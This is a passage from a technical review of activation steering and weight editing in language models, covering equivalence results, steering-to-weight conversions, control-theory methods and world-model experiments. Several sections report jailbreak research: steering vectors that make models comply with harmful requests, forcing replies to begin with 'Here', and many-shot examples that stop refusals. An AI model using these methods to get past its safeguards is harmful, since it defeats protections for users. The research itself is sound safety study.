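The matrices W_g and W_u each turn the input h into a longer vector. The fixed nonlinear function φ acts on each entry of W_g h separately, and ⊙ multiplies the result by W_u h entry by entry. W_d turns the product m back into a vector of the original size.

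A small shift from h to h + Δh changes the output by approximately

W_d [s ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where s = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) measures how strongly each entry of m responds to the gate. Small changes to the three matrices change the output by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [s ⊙ ((ΔW_g)h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ((ΔW_u)h)]

The brackets in the two expressions have the same form, with (ΔW_g)h in place of W_g Δh and (ΔW_u)h in place of W_u Δh. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the first expression because it comes from changing the MLP's output weights, W_d, and an edit to the input acts before those weights are applied. An edit after the MLP can add this term to the output.

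To match the terms inside the brackets, a single shift Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h. Since m usually has several times as many entries as h, there are more equations than unknowns, and in general no such shift exists. However, an edit that picks a new Δh for each input can sometimes make up for the missing term. In an MLP with one number at each step, all weights equal to 1 and φ(a) = max(0, a), a positive h gives an output of h². Raising W_d by 10 per cent then raises every output by 10 per cent. Raising each h by about 5 per cent has the same effect, but adding the same constant to every h does not.

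The equivalence also holds only for small changes. In the one-number MLP, h = 2 gives an output of 4. For a shift of 0.1, the approximation gives 4.4 and the true output is 4.41. For a shift of 4, the approximation gives 20 and the true output is 36. Strong steering makes large changes, for which Adila and colleagues say the link may fail.

They recommend editing later still, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. Fine-tuning usually changes attention as well, and an edit to the MLP's output alone misses those changes. In the small Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70 per cent of the magnitude of the whole stream. An edit with no limits on its form could copy a fine-tuned model exactly by adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations after each layer. Practical edits are simple functions of their input vector, so they are limited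 by the information it contains. For example, if W_d were zero, the MLP's output would be zero for every token, and a linear edit that takes only that output as input could add only a constant. An edit after the whole layer could still use everything else in the stream.

The later position is a disadvantage if the useful edit depends on the MLP's output alone, because the edit has to recover that output from its sum with the rest of the stream. A linear edit can do this without error if the MLP's outputs and the rest of the stream lie in separate subspaces. Otherwise there is an error, which Adila and colleagues express through the angles between the two sets of data. Their trained edit came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average in the preprint, and within 0.4 to 1.5 per cent in the conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. But it ran at every layer,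 and the experiments do not fully separate the benefit of the position from the benefit of editing all the layers.

### Functions that only one method can reach

Weight edits and activation edits can also differ in which functions they can produce, even when the edits can be any size. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that computes x + ReLU(x), where x is a single number in the residual stream and ReLU(x) = max(0, x) stands in for the MLP. This function has slope 1 for negative x and slope 2 for positive x.

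A weight edit that rescales the MLP's output gives x + α ReLU(x). It can set the right slope (x > 0) to any value, but the left slope (x < 0) stays at 1. An activation edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum by β, which gives β(x + ReLU(x)). This can change both slopes, but the right slope is always twice the left. Suppose the target function is 3x − 2 ReLU(x), which has a left slope of 3 and a right slope of 1. Neither edit can produce this function alone, but they can produce it together if the weight edit changes the MLP's output weight from 1 to −2/3 and the activation edit then triples the sum.

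The same argument works for vectors. Write the layer as x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is what the MLP computes before its last matrix W₂. A weight edit δW followed by a linear activation edit δh gives

(I + δh)(x + (W₂ + δW)F(x))

Setting δh = A − I and δW = A⁻¹B − W₂ gives Ax + BF(x) for chosen matrices A and B, provided A has an inverse, as almost every square matrix does. The published proof has A − I where A should be, but its conclusion still holds. The method fails for a function such as ReLU(x) alone, because A would be zero and the activation edit would set the whole sum to zero.

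This argument assumes that fine-tuning does not change F and that the MLP cannot output x itself. A real MLP may be able to do so with just two ReLU units, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). So the example proves that the two methods can differ, but does not show how often the difference matters in a large model.

Adila and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of edit at once, which they call joint adaptation. At first it barely beat either method alone. Early in training, both edits learn from the same errors, and the directions they learn come mostly from two products, one of the errors with the layer's output and the other of the errors with F(x). In a Llama model on the commonsense test Winogrande, these products had nearly the same main directions, so the two edits learned much the same correction. To avoid this, training keeps their outputs at right angles. It replaces U, the matrix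 that writes the activation edit's output, with (I − VVᵀ)U, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the outputs of the LoRA correction. This is the projection identity with several directions instead of one.

The constraint improved the joint method in seven of nine combinations of model and task, made no difference in one and made it worse in one. The constrained joint method beat both LoRA alone and the activation edit alone in four of the nine. These results give some support to the idea that the two edits complement each other, but much less than one might expect from the algebra.

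### A prompt as a weight update

For one token at a time, a weight edit can reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning without training*, first for a simplified block in which attention feeds directly into an MLP. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP when the model runs without the prompt, and a + δ the vector that reaches it with the prompt. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W. The aim is to find a change ΔW for which

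(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW = Wδaᵀ/‖a‖² by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². For example, if W = I, a = (1, 2) and δ = (2, −1), then ΔW has rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4), and (I + ΔW)a = (3, 1), which is a + δ. Like the projection edit, ΔW has rank one. It does not change the output for inputs at right angles to a.

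In a real transformer, the vector a also bypasses the MLP and stays in the residual stream, so the weight version must also add δ to the output, which it can do through the MLP's final bias. A prompt's effect on one block is therefore a rank-one change to a matrix plus an added vector. Dherin and colleagues compare the matrix change to the updates that ROME uses to edit facts, and the added vector to steering vectors. They checked the algebra on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

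*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks. Goldwaser and colleagues extend it to gated MLPs without biases. In Llama models, a second rank-one update, to the MLP's last matrix, can supply δ. In Gemma models, which rescale the MLP's output entry by entry, changing the scale factors can supply δ. Calculating this change requires dividing by the MLP's output, so it is unstable when some of its entries are close to zero.

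They tried it on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the edited model, which did not see the prompt, chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the two agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable version of the update raised agreement to 100 per cent.

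However, these experiments used new weights for every token, and computing those weights required running the model with the prompt first. The theorem therefore does not remove the need for the prompt. It also does not explain why transformers can learn from examples in a prompt, because it requires little more than an MLP that begins with a matrix multiplication, and so also covers untrained and recurrent networks. Dherin and colleagues describe the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but concede that any series of additive updates can be described this way. The converse of the theorem does not hold, because steering can put a model in a state that no prompt produces.

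### One patch for every token

To replace a prompt permanently, a single weight edit has to work for many tokens. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for the edit that is the best compromise between tokens. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record the vectors aᵢ and δᵢ for each token i.

When the edit adds a constant vector, the vector closest to all the δᵢ in squared error is their average. This equals the average activation with the instruction minus the average without it, which is the usual kind of steering vector. The result gives some justification for a method that people had already found to work. But the average is only the best match to the activations, and may not be the best vector for producing the behaviour. The result also doesn't specify which tokens to average over, and Ye and colleagues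 found that this choice makes a large difference.

For the matrix, the method minimises Σ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖², and the solution is

M = (Σ (Wδᵢ)aᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is a sum of rank-one updates, one for each token. The second corrects for overlap between the aᵢ, so that a direction shared by many tokens is not counted repeatedly. The inverse exists only if the aᵢ span the whole space, which requires at least as many tokens as each vector has entries. With fewer tokens, many matrices fit equally well, and a penalty on large entries can select one. The engineer applies the patch layer by layer, recomputing the activations each time.

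Mazzawi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B, using five to ten examples for most tasks. The scores are percentages:

| Task | With the instruction | With the patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
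| The same, with questions worded differently | not reported | 42.7 |

(The French scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others are the share of correct answers.)

The arithmetic result shows that a lasting patch can replace a simple instruction. The patch also did well at rewriting toxic comments, with 6.2 per cent of its rewrites toxic against 6.7 per cent with the instruction. But its rewrites kept less of the original meaning, with a similarity score of 62.2 against 68.1. The result on capitals is harder to explain, because the model already knew many of them and the patch only had to make it name them. In the dictionary test, the patch seems to have learned the wording of the questions as well as the dictionary's contents. Even with only four entries, rewording the questions lowered accuracy from 100 to 83.3 per cent. Mazzawi and colleagues describe this as overfitting and suggest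 stronger penalties, which they leave for future work.

### Converting steering vectors into weight edits

Two other methods start from a steering signal instead of an instruction. *Steer2Edit*, by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), uses a steering vector v to decide which parts of the network to change. The candidates are the output matrix of each attention head and the output weights of each MLP neuron. Each of these parts, with weights W, receives the update

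ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length one and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length one. The factor v̂ confines the change in the output to the steering direction. The factor k̂ makes the change largest for inputs on which the part already writes strongly along that direction.

The number λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the part's output for an average input. If the absolute value of g is below a threshold, λ is zero and the part is not edited. Otherwise, λ is proportional to the amount by which the absolute value exceeds the threshold, and it has the same sign as g. If the threshold is 0.2 and the scale factor is 5, parts with g equal to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 receive λ of 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The method thus strengthens parts that usually push towards the behaviour and weakens those that usually push against it.

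By the formula, the update multiplies whatever a part already writes along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖, whereas steering adds the same amount for every input. If the factor is 1.5, a part that wrote 2 units along v̂ for one input and nothing for another will write 3 and 0 after the edit. So *Steer2Edit* uses the steering vector as a guide for editing the weights and does not try to reproduce the effect of adding v.

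In tests on six models of 2 to 8 billion weights, Sun and colleagues compared *Steer2Edit* with three kinds of steering at matched performance on unrelated tasks. On average, it did 17.2 per cent better than the strongest steering method at refusing harmful requests, 9.8 per cent better on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent better at shortening a model's reasoning. Contrastive Activation Addition came close in one case, the refusal test on Mistral 7B. Two of the steering methods edited only one layer, but *Steer2Edit* could change parts throughout the network, so some of the gain may come from its wider reach. The edits showed that refusal and truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads, while the length of reasoning depended mostly on many MLP neurons across many layers.

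*WAQS* instead looks for a more flexible activation edit that still folds into the weights exactly. Zhu and Khalili train a probe that gives each activation x a score

f(x) = xᵀPx + p·x + q

where P is a symmetric matrix, p is a vector and q is a number. They then move x in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which gives x + α(2Px + p). Unlike a steering vector, this edit changes from one activation to the next, but it is affine, so it can become a change to W and b. Setting P to zero gives an ordinary steering vector. Setting p to zero and 2αP to −ddᵀ gives projection. Zhu and Khalili also prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic one leads to an affine edit by this route.

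A quadratic score helps when the two groups of activations have different spreads. In the earlier example, an activation was 0, 2 or 4 on toxic sentences and 5, 6 or 7 on harmless ones. If both groups follow normal distributions with those averages and variances, the best score gives a shift of α(8.25 − 1.125x). With α = 2/3, this moves 0, 2 and 4 to 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The lowest value moves furthest, and all three end up within the harmless range, as with Linear-AcT.

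On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B gave truthful answers 41.6 per cent of the time with *WAQS* and 39.5 per cent with a difference between averages. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 42.2 and 37.2. *WAQS* also made Llama-2-7B worse at predicting ordinary text (a loss of 2.41 against 2.17). When Zhu and Khalili replaced the changing shift with its average over the training data, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness fell from 20.4 to 13.5, about the same as for a linear probe (13.3). The benefit therefore came from adapting the edit to each activation. The results on refusal are less clear. Zhu and Khalili write that *WAQS* had the lowest success rate for all three attacks, but in their results table another steering method scored 0 on one of them, against 9 for *WAQS*.

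Either conversion produces an ordinary weight file that runs on standard software without steering code. However, the operator can no longer choose the edit's strength for each request, limit it to certain tokens or switch it off halfway through a reply without loading other weights. *WAQS* is exact only where a linear unit produces the activation or takes it as input, so it does not cover edits to the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Conversion also saves little computation. For vectors of 4,096 entries and the rank-one probes in the main tests, running the edit live would take about 16,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself performs several billion.

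## Mathematical results: what steering can reach and what it reveals

For any one prompt and token, some weight edit reproduces the prompt's effect exactly. But *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model in an internal state that no prompt can produce. This matters for safety testing because researchers sometimes steer a model into harmful behaviour and conclude that users could get the same behaviour by prompting.

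### States that no prompt produces

LLaMA-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation per position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with 4,096 dimensions, and together they have zero volume. If an engineer adds a random vector to one of them, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one third.

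Engineers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random, and the steered activation can then exactly match one that a prompt produces. For example, suppose v is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Adding v to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love". Mishra and colleagues therefore assume that each side of the contrast contains at least two prompts, and prove that exact matches then almost never occur.

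Their proof treats the weights Θ as the variable. Take one prompt for the steered model and another for the unsteered model, and pick a position in each. Let r(Θ) and r′(Θ) be the activations there before steering, and let v(Θ) be the steering vector that the same weights give. The squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's activation is

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r(Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

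This is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. The proof needs a smooth function such as GELU inside the MLPs, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable is zero either everywhere or at finitely many points.

It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights, however unrealistic, for which g is not zero. When the two positions i and k differ, Mishra and colleagues switch off attention and the MLPs and set every token's starting vector to zero, so each activation is just a vector that marks its position. In this model, g is zero only if every prompt on one side of the contrast has length k and every prompt on the other side has length i, which they assume is not the case. The remaining cases need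 more elaborate weights. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that allow any match still have no volume, and random starting weights are almost surely not among them. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues to show that training does not undo this.

The proof also assumes that the model adds a position vector to each token's vector, as GPT-2 does. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the experiments encode position inside attention instead, so the proof does not strictly cover them, though a similar proof may well do so.

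An engineer could still force a match by setting v to r′ − r for two chosen prompts. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match then almost surely ends at the next token. The same vector would produce a second match only if the activation changed by exactly the same amount between the two tokens in both runs.

### Exact matches, near matches and outputs

The theorem is only about exact equality, so it applies even to a steering vector scaled down by a factor of a billion, which would not change what the model writes. It doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt can produce, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

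The proof ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a vector of 4,096 entries has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, while there are about 2⁶⁹⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 4,096 tokens, so some different prompts must share an activation. The zero-probability argument therefore can't rule out that a prompt reaches a particular steered activation, although this doesn't show that one can.

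Mishra and colleagues ran experiments on three models with about a billion weights or fewer. They used vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. In the first test, they tried to recover prompts from activations with an algorithm called SipIt. SipIt goes through the vocabulary at the first position until it finds a token that produces the given activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

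This failure is weak evidence. At the first position, SipIt compares the steered activation only with those of single tokens, about 128,000 in Llama, and there was little reason to expect a match. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. A more informative finding is that the closest token was usually the original one, even at high strengths, so the vectors did not move the activations towards those of other words.

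The second test allowed longer prompts. The researchers placed up to 64 other harmful questions with compliant answers before the harmful question. This is a known way to stop a model from refusing. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began to comply, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompt and the vector seem to have led to similar behaviour through different states. However, total distance is a crude measure, because a long list of examples also changes parts of the activations that are unrelated to refusal. The distance can therefore grow even if the component along the refusal direction moves towards its steered value.

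The same model could also copy a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained it, again with activations that differed from the steered ones. The theorem covers only internal states, and here different states produced the same text, so the theorem does not support the claim in one of the paper's captions that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt".

Researchers have to test each model to find out whether any prompt can produce the same behaviour as steering. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with forcing the reply to begin with "Here", using 572 harmful requests. They counted a reply as compliant if it contained no stock refusal phrase. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the forced opening raised compliance from 3.8 to 92.8 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for steering. In a version of the model trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations, the forced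 opening never worked, but steering still worked 91.0 per cent of the time. Another text-only attack might work on that model, but the success of steering does not prove that one exists.

### The same argument for weight edits

Mishra and colleagues' theorem also applies to one kind of weight edit, although they do not prove any results specifically about weight edits. Adding a steering vector v to a bias has the same effect as adding it to the activations at every position, so a model with the edited bias also produces activations that the original model almost surely never produces.

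For other weight edits, one would compare the original model on one prompt with the edited model on another. If smooth operations compute the edit from the original weights, as a few steps of fine-tuning usually do, the squared distance is again a real-analytic function of those weights. The proof then needs only one setting for which the distance is not zero. (No such setting exists for a layer that the edit leaves unchanged, so the argument applies only from the edited layer onwards.)

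Steering is therefore not the only way to reach states that the original model cannot reach by prompting. It seems different from fine-tuning partly because people usually treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, whose own prompts reach its states by definition. If a vector is permanently added to a model, the prompts of the resulting model also reach its states by definition.

### Different vectors with the same effect

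If different internal states can lead to the same text, different steering vectors may also have the same effect. A vector's success would then be weaker evidence of how the model represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*) argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given one, and that behaviour alone therefore cannot show which one matches the model's representation.

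The main argument uses a matrix J, which gives the change in each output token's score for a small change in each entry of the activation. Adding αv to the activation changes the scores by approximately αJv. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as v. For example, if J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have approximately the same effect because they differ only in the third entry, which J multiplies by zero. Testing more prompts doesn't help distinguish such vectors if the same directions have no effect on the output for all of them.

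In a language model, every direction may affect the output at least slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, J has about 128,000 rows and only 4,096 columns, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on J's effective rank, which counts only the directions to which the output responds appreciably. They estimate it at 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But the output may respond weakly to the other directions, and a long enough vector along one of them could change the output.

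The approximation also holds only for small edits, and J describes only their effect on the next token's scores. A vector that leaves those scores unchanged can still alter the keys and values that later tokens attend to.

They also point out that one can rewrite a network so that its activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, with the weights adjusted to compensate. The vector Av then has the same effect in the new network as v had in the old one. This is correct, but it compares two networks, whereas an engineer steering a model works with fixed weights.

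### Equal effects or no effects

To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added a random vector v⊥ at right angles to it. They then scored the resulting texts from 0 to 1 using word lists and features such as sentence length. An earlier version of the paper gives these results for three traits, averaged over ten random vectors:

| Model and trait | Difference between v and v + v⊥ | Correlation between their scores | Effect of v⊥ alone, as a percentage of v's |
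|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9 |

Cohen's d measures the difference as the gap between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. Researchers usually call anything below 0.2 negligible, so v and v + v⊥ look equivalent.

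The last column casts doubt on this. If v⊥ lay in the null space, its effect on its own would be close to 0 per cent of v's. Instead, a random vector scored as well as the vector for formality. Most likely, neither vector moved the scores much, and both sets of texts scored about the same as unsteered text would have.

Another result suggests the same thing. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the steering strength from 0 to 2 in Qwen, the formality scores for v and v + v⊥ stayed within 0.022 of each other, a difference they describe as less than 2.5 per cent. That implies scores of roughly 0.9 out of 1, which would leave little room for steering to raise them.

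They had also expected a high correlation between the two sets of scores but did not find one. This is hard to interpret because the model samples tokens at random, so even scores from two runs with the same vector would not correlate perfectly.

The added vectors may also have been too small to matter. The current version of the paper uses vectors of length one and does not give the length of v. If v also has length one, v + v⊥ points 45 degrees away from v, but if v has length 10, the angle is less than 6 degrees. The earlier version says that the perturbed vector was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always makes v longer, so only a vector that is small relative to v can meet that condition.

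On Qwen, a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the token scores about as much as v did, so such vectors do affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the perpendicular vector pushes the token scores in many directions and that its effects on the trait average out. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim they set out to prove. It implies that a random vector has little effect on the average formality of a text, though it may change the text itself a good deal.

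The current version covers five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and adds prompts on new topics and in new genres. It also reports two vectors that have similar measured effects but point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. The null-space argument allows this. For example, the vectors (1, 1.83) and (1, −1.83) have that cosine similarity, and they have identical effects if the second entry doesn't affect the output. But the measured effects would also be similar if both vectors barely changed the score. Comparing the effects of v and −v would help distinguish these explanations, because reversing a vector that works should push the trait the other way.

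Steering vectors are still probably not unique. Stoehr and colleagues got a different direction every time they trained a vector for the same task. This is better evidence because training selected each vector for its effect on the model's answers.

### Keeping an activation within limits

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, provides methods for choosing corrections that keep a system within set limits. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) applies this theory to a network's activations. The paper uses "control" only for methods that guarantee a result and "steering" for methods that only push toward one.

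LiSeCo, short for Linear Semantic Control, starts with a linear probe at each layer. The probe estimates a property of the text, such as the probability that it is toxic, from the activation x. It computes σ(w·x), where w is a vector of learned weights and σ turns any number into a probability. The engineer chooses a maximum probability p. If the probe's reading is at or below p, LiSeCo leaves the activation alone. Otherwise, it adds

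θ = [(ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x) / ‖w‖²] w

For example, let w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0). Then w·x = 3, and the probe reads 95 per cent. To bring the reading down to 50 per cent, w·x has to fall to 0. The formula gives θ = (−0.36, −0.48), which moves the activation to (0.64, −0.48). No shorter vector would be enough, because the reading changes fastest along w.

LiSeCo applies the cap from the earlier table of operations, with the probe's weights as the direction and a threshold that the engineer can state as a probability. It can also enforce a floor.

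LiSeCo guarantees that, immediately after each edit, the probe's reading at that layer is within the limits. Each edit is the smallest that achieves this at its layer, but the edits together may not be the smallest total change across the network. Finding the smallest total change would require working backwards through all the layers for every token, which would be slow and might still miss the best solution, so Cheng and Amo Alonso solve the problem for each layer separately. The next layer can push the activation back outside the limits, and LiSeCo then corrects it again if it controls that layer.

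### From a probe's reading to the text

Guaranteeing the probe's reading does not guarantee what the model writes. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat the link between the two as a hypothesis to test, and offer a theoretical guarantee for text only under strict extra assumptions. One problem is that the probes make mistakes. On text held back from training, they were right about 90 per cent of the time for toxicity and 80 per cent for sentiment.

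Even a perfect probe would not ensure that LiSeCo makes the text less toxic. Suppose every natural activation contains two copies of the text's toxicity t, as (t, t), and the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads only the first copy is right about every natural text, because the two copies always agree. LiSeCo then lowers the first copy until the probe's reading is within the limit, but it leaves the second unchanged, so the model writes exactly what it would have written without the edit. In terms of the null-space argument, the edit lies entirely along a direction that does not affect the output. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the probe's reading.

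The evidence that LiSeCo changes behaviour comes from experiments. Cheng and Amo Alonso report that on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, tighter limits made the text less toxic or less negative while it stayed natural. The same classifiers scored this text and labelled the probes' training data, so a classifier error could affect both the edit and its evaluation.

### Correcting errors across layers

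*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a network as successive moments in time. At layer k, the error that the controller should reduce to zero is r(k), the usual difference between average activations.

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of r(k), which engineers call proportional control. Its weakness is that it can leave a constant error when something keeps disturbing the system. In a transformer, the disturbance arises because layers respond differently to different prompts. PID steering (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds two more terms:

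u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The second term keeps growing while an error persists. The third responds to the change since the previous layer and reduces overshooting.

Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 4. The proportional correction halves it at each layer, and a disturbance then adds 1. The error goes from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and settles at 2. With an integral term of strength K_i = 0.1, the error goes from 4 to 3, 2.1 and 1.35, dips below zero at the seventh layer and then settles at zero.

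Nguyen and colleagues claim that, with suitable settings, the error stays bounded and the integral term removes the part of the disturbance that an edit can counteract. The claim covers only the average gap between two sets of training prompts, which can be zero even when every prompt has an error, for example 3 on half of them and −3 on the other half. The analysis also replaces each layer with a linear approximation, and the network needs enough layers for the error to settle. One of their demonstrations used a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, several times as many as LLaMA-3-8B has.

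Despite the paper's title, PID steering gets no feedback from the user's prompt. Engineers compute the vectors in advance from the training prompts and add the same ones regardless of the current activations. LiSeCo is closer to feedback control, because it uses each activation to determine whether to change it.

The stability proof for the integral term also contains a mistake. Let M be a bound on how much a layer can amplify an error, q a bound on the fraction left after the proportional correction, and h the strength of the integral term. According to the proof, the system is stable if q + Mh is less than 1. But the constant term of the polynomial it uses should be q − Mh instead of q + Mh. With the correct sign, the proof's upper bound grows without limit for any positive h, so the proof no longer shows that the error stays bounded.

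The claim itself is also false as stated. Suppose each layer multiplies an error by −0.5, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and no derivative term. Then q = 0 and Mh = 0.05, which meets the condition, but the accumulated error grows by about 5 per cent per layer. The condition does work when the error is a single number that every layer multiplies by the same positive factor. Transformer layers mostly pass their input on, so such a sign reversal is unlikely on average. The errors also settled in the paper's demonstrations. A general proof would need an extra assumption that rules out these reversals.

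PID steering nevertheless did well in tests of behaviour. In Llama3-8B, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent, while the version with only a proportional term reduced it to 1.21 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also steered models to comply with harmful requests. PID steering succeeded more often than steering with a plain difference between averages, by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points in the five models of their main comparison and by 1.3 points in the smaller Llama3.2-3B. The evidence for the method is experimental, since no theorem connects the average gap in activations to these success rates.

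## Experiments in which the correct result is known

When steering makes a model's text less toxic, it may have changed an internal estimate of toxicity or only made some words more likely. Nobody can say exactly what the model would have written in the first case. A game with fixed rules avoids this problem. Suppose an engineer tries to turn a white piece black in a model's internal record of a board. The rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the engineer can check the model's predictions against them. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular move would give the right result on only some boards.

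### A board game and a maze

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The model received only lists of moves, not the board, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

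The researchers trained a nonlinear probe to read the Othello board from the model's activations. To flip a disc, they used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe read the altered board. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and can restore the original disc. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions and counted every move that the model wrongly included or missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, and that an ordinary prompt therefore could not produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

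In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got similar results by adding vectors. For each square they had directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", taken from the linear classifier that reads the board with 99 per cent accuracy. Adding the right direction at every layer left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one. The direction for a square is the same on every board, but the moves it makes legal depend on the other squares, so later layers must combine information about the changed square with information about the others. Both teams scored only the next move, so their results don't show whether an altered board would last for the rest of a game.

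The other early case is a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in new mazes the network sometimes heads for that corner and ignores the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though some places were hard to reach this way.

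To check what the 11 grids contained, the researchers replaced them with the corresponding grids from another maze. This changed the network's most probable move at a fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The grids therefore carried mostly the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

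They also made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the activations at the starting square with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the network mostly ignore the cheese, while adding it did nothing. The correct result is the path the network takes when there is no cheese. In an earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the group found that subtracting the vector sometimes, but not always, produced exactly this path, so it comes close to removing the cheese but isn't equivalent. Adding random numbers of similar size made the network's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector did not work by damaging the network generally.

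### A walk with a hidden bit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task to distinguish a change in the state a model tracks from a change in its answer. The model reads a series of moves and tracks the state they lead to. One version uses the quaternions, which extend ordinary numbers with three units, i, j and k. There are eight possible states, ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. The order of the moves matters. Starting from 1, the moves i and then j lead to ji = −k, while j and then i lead to ij = k.

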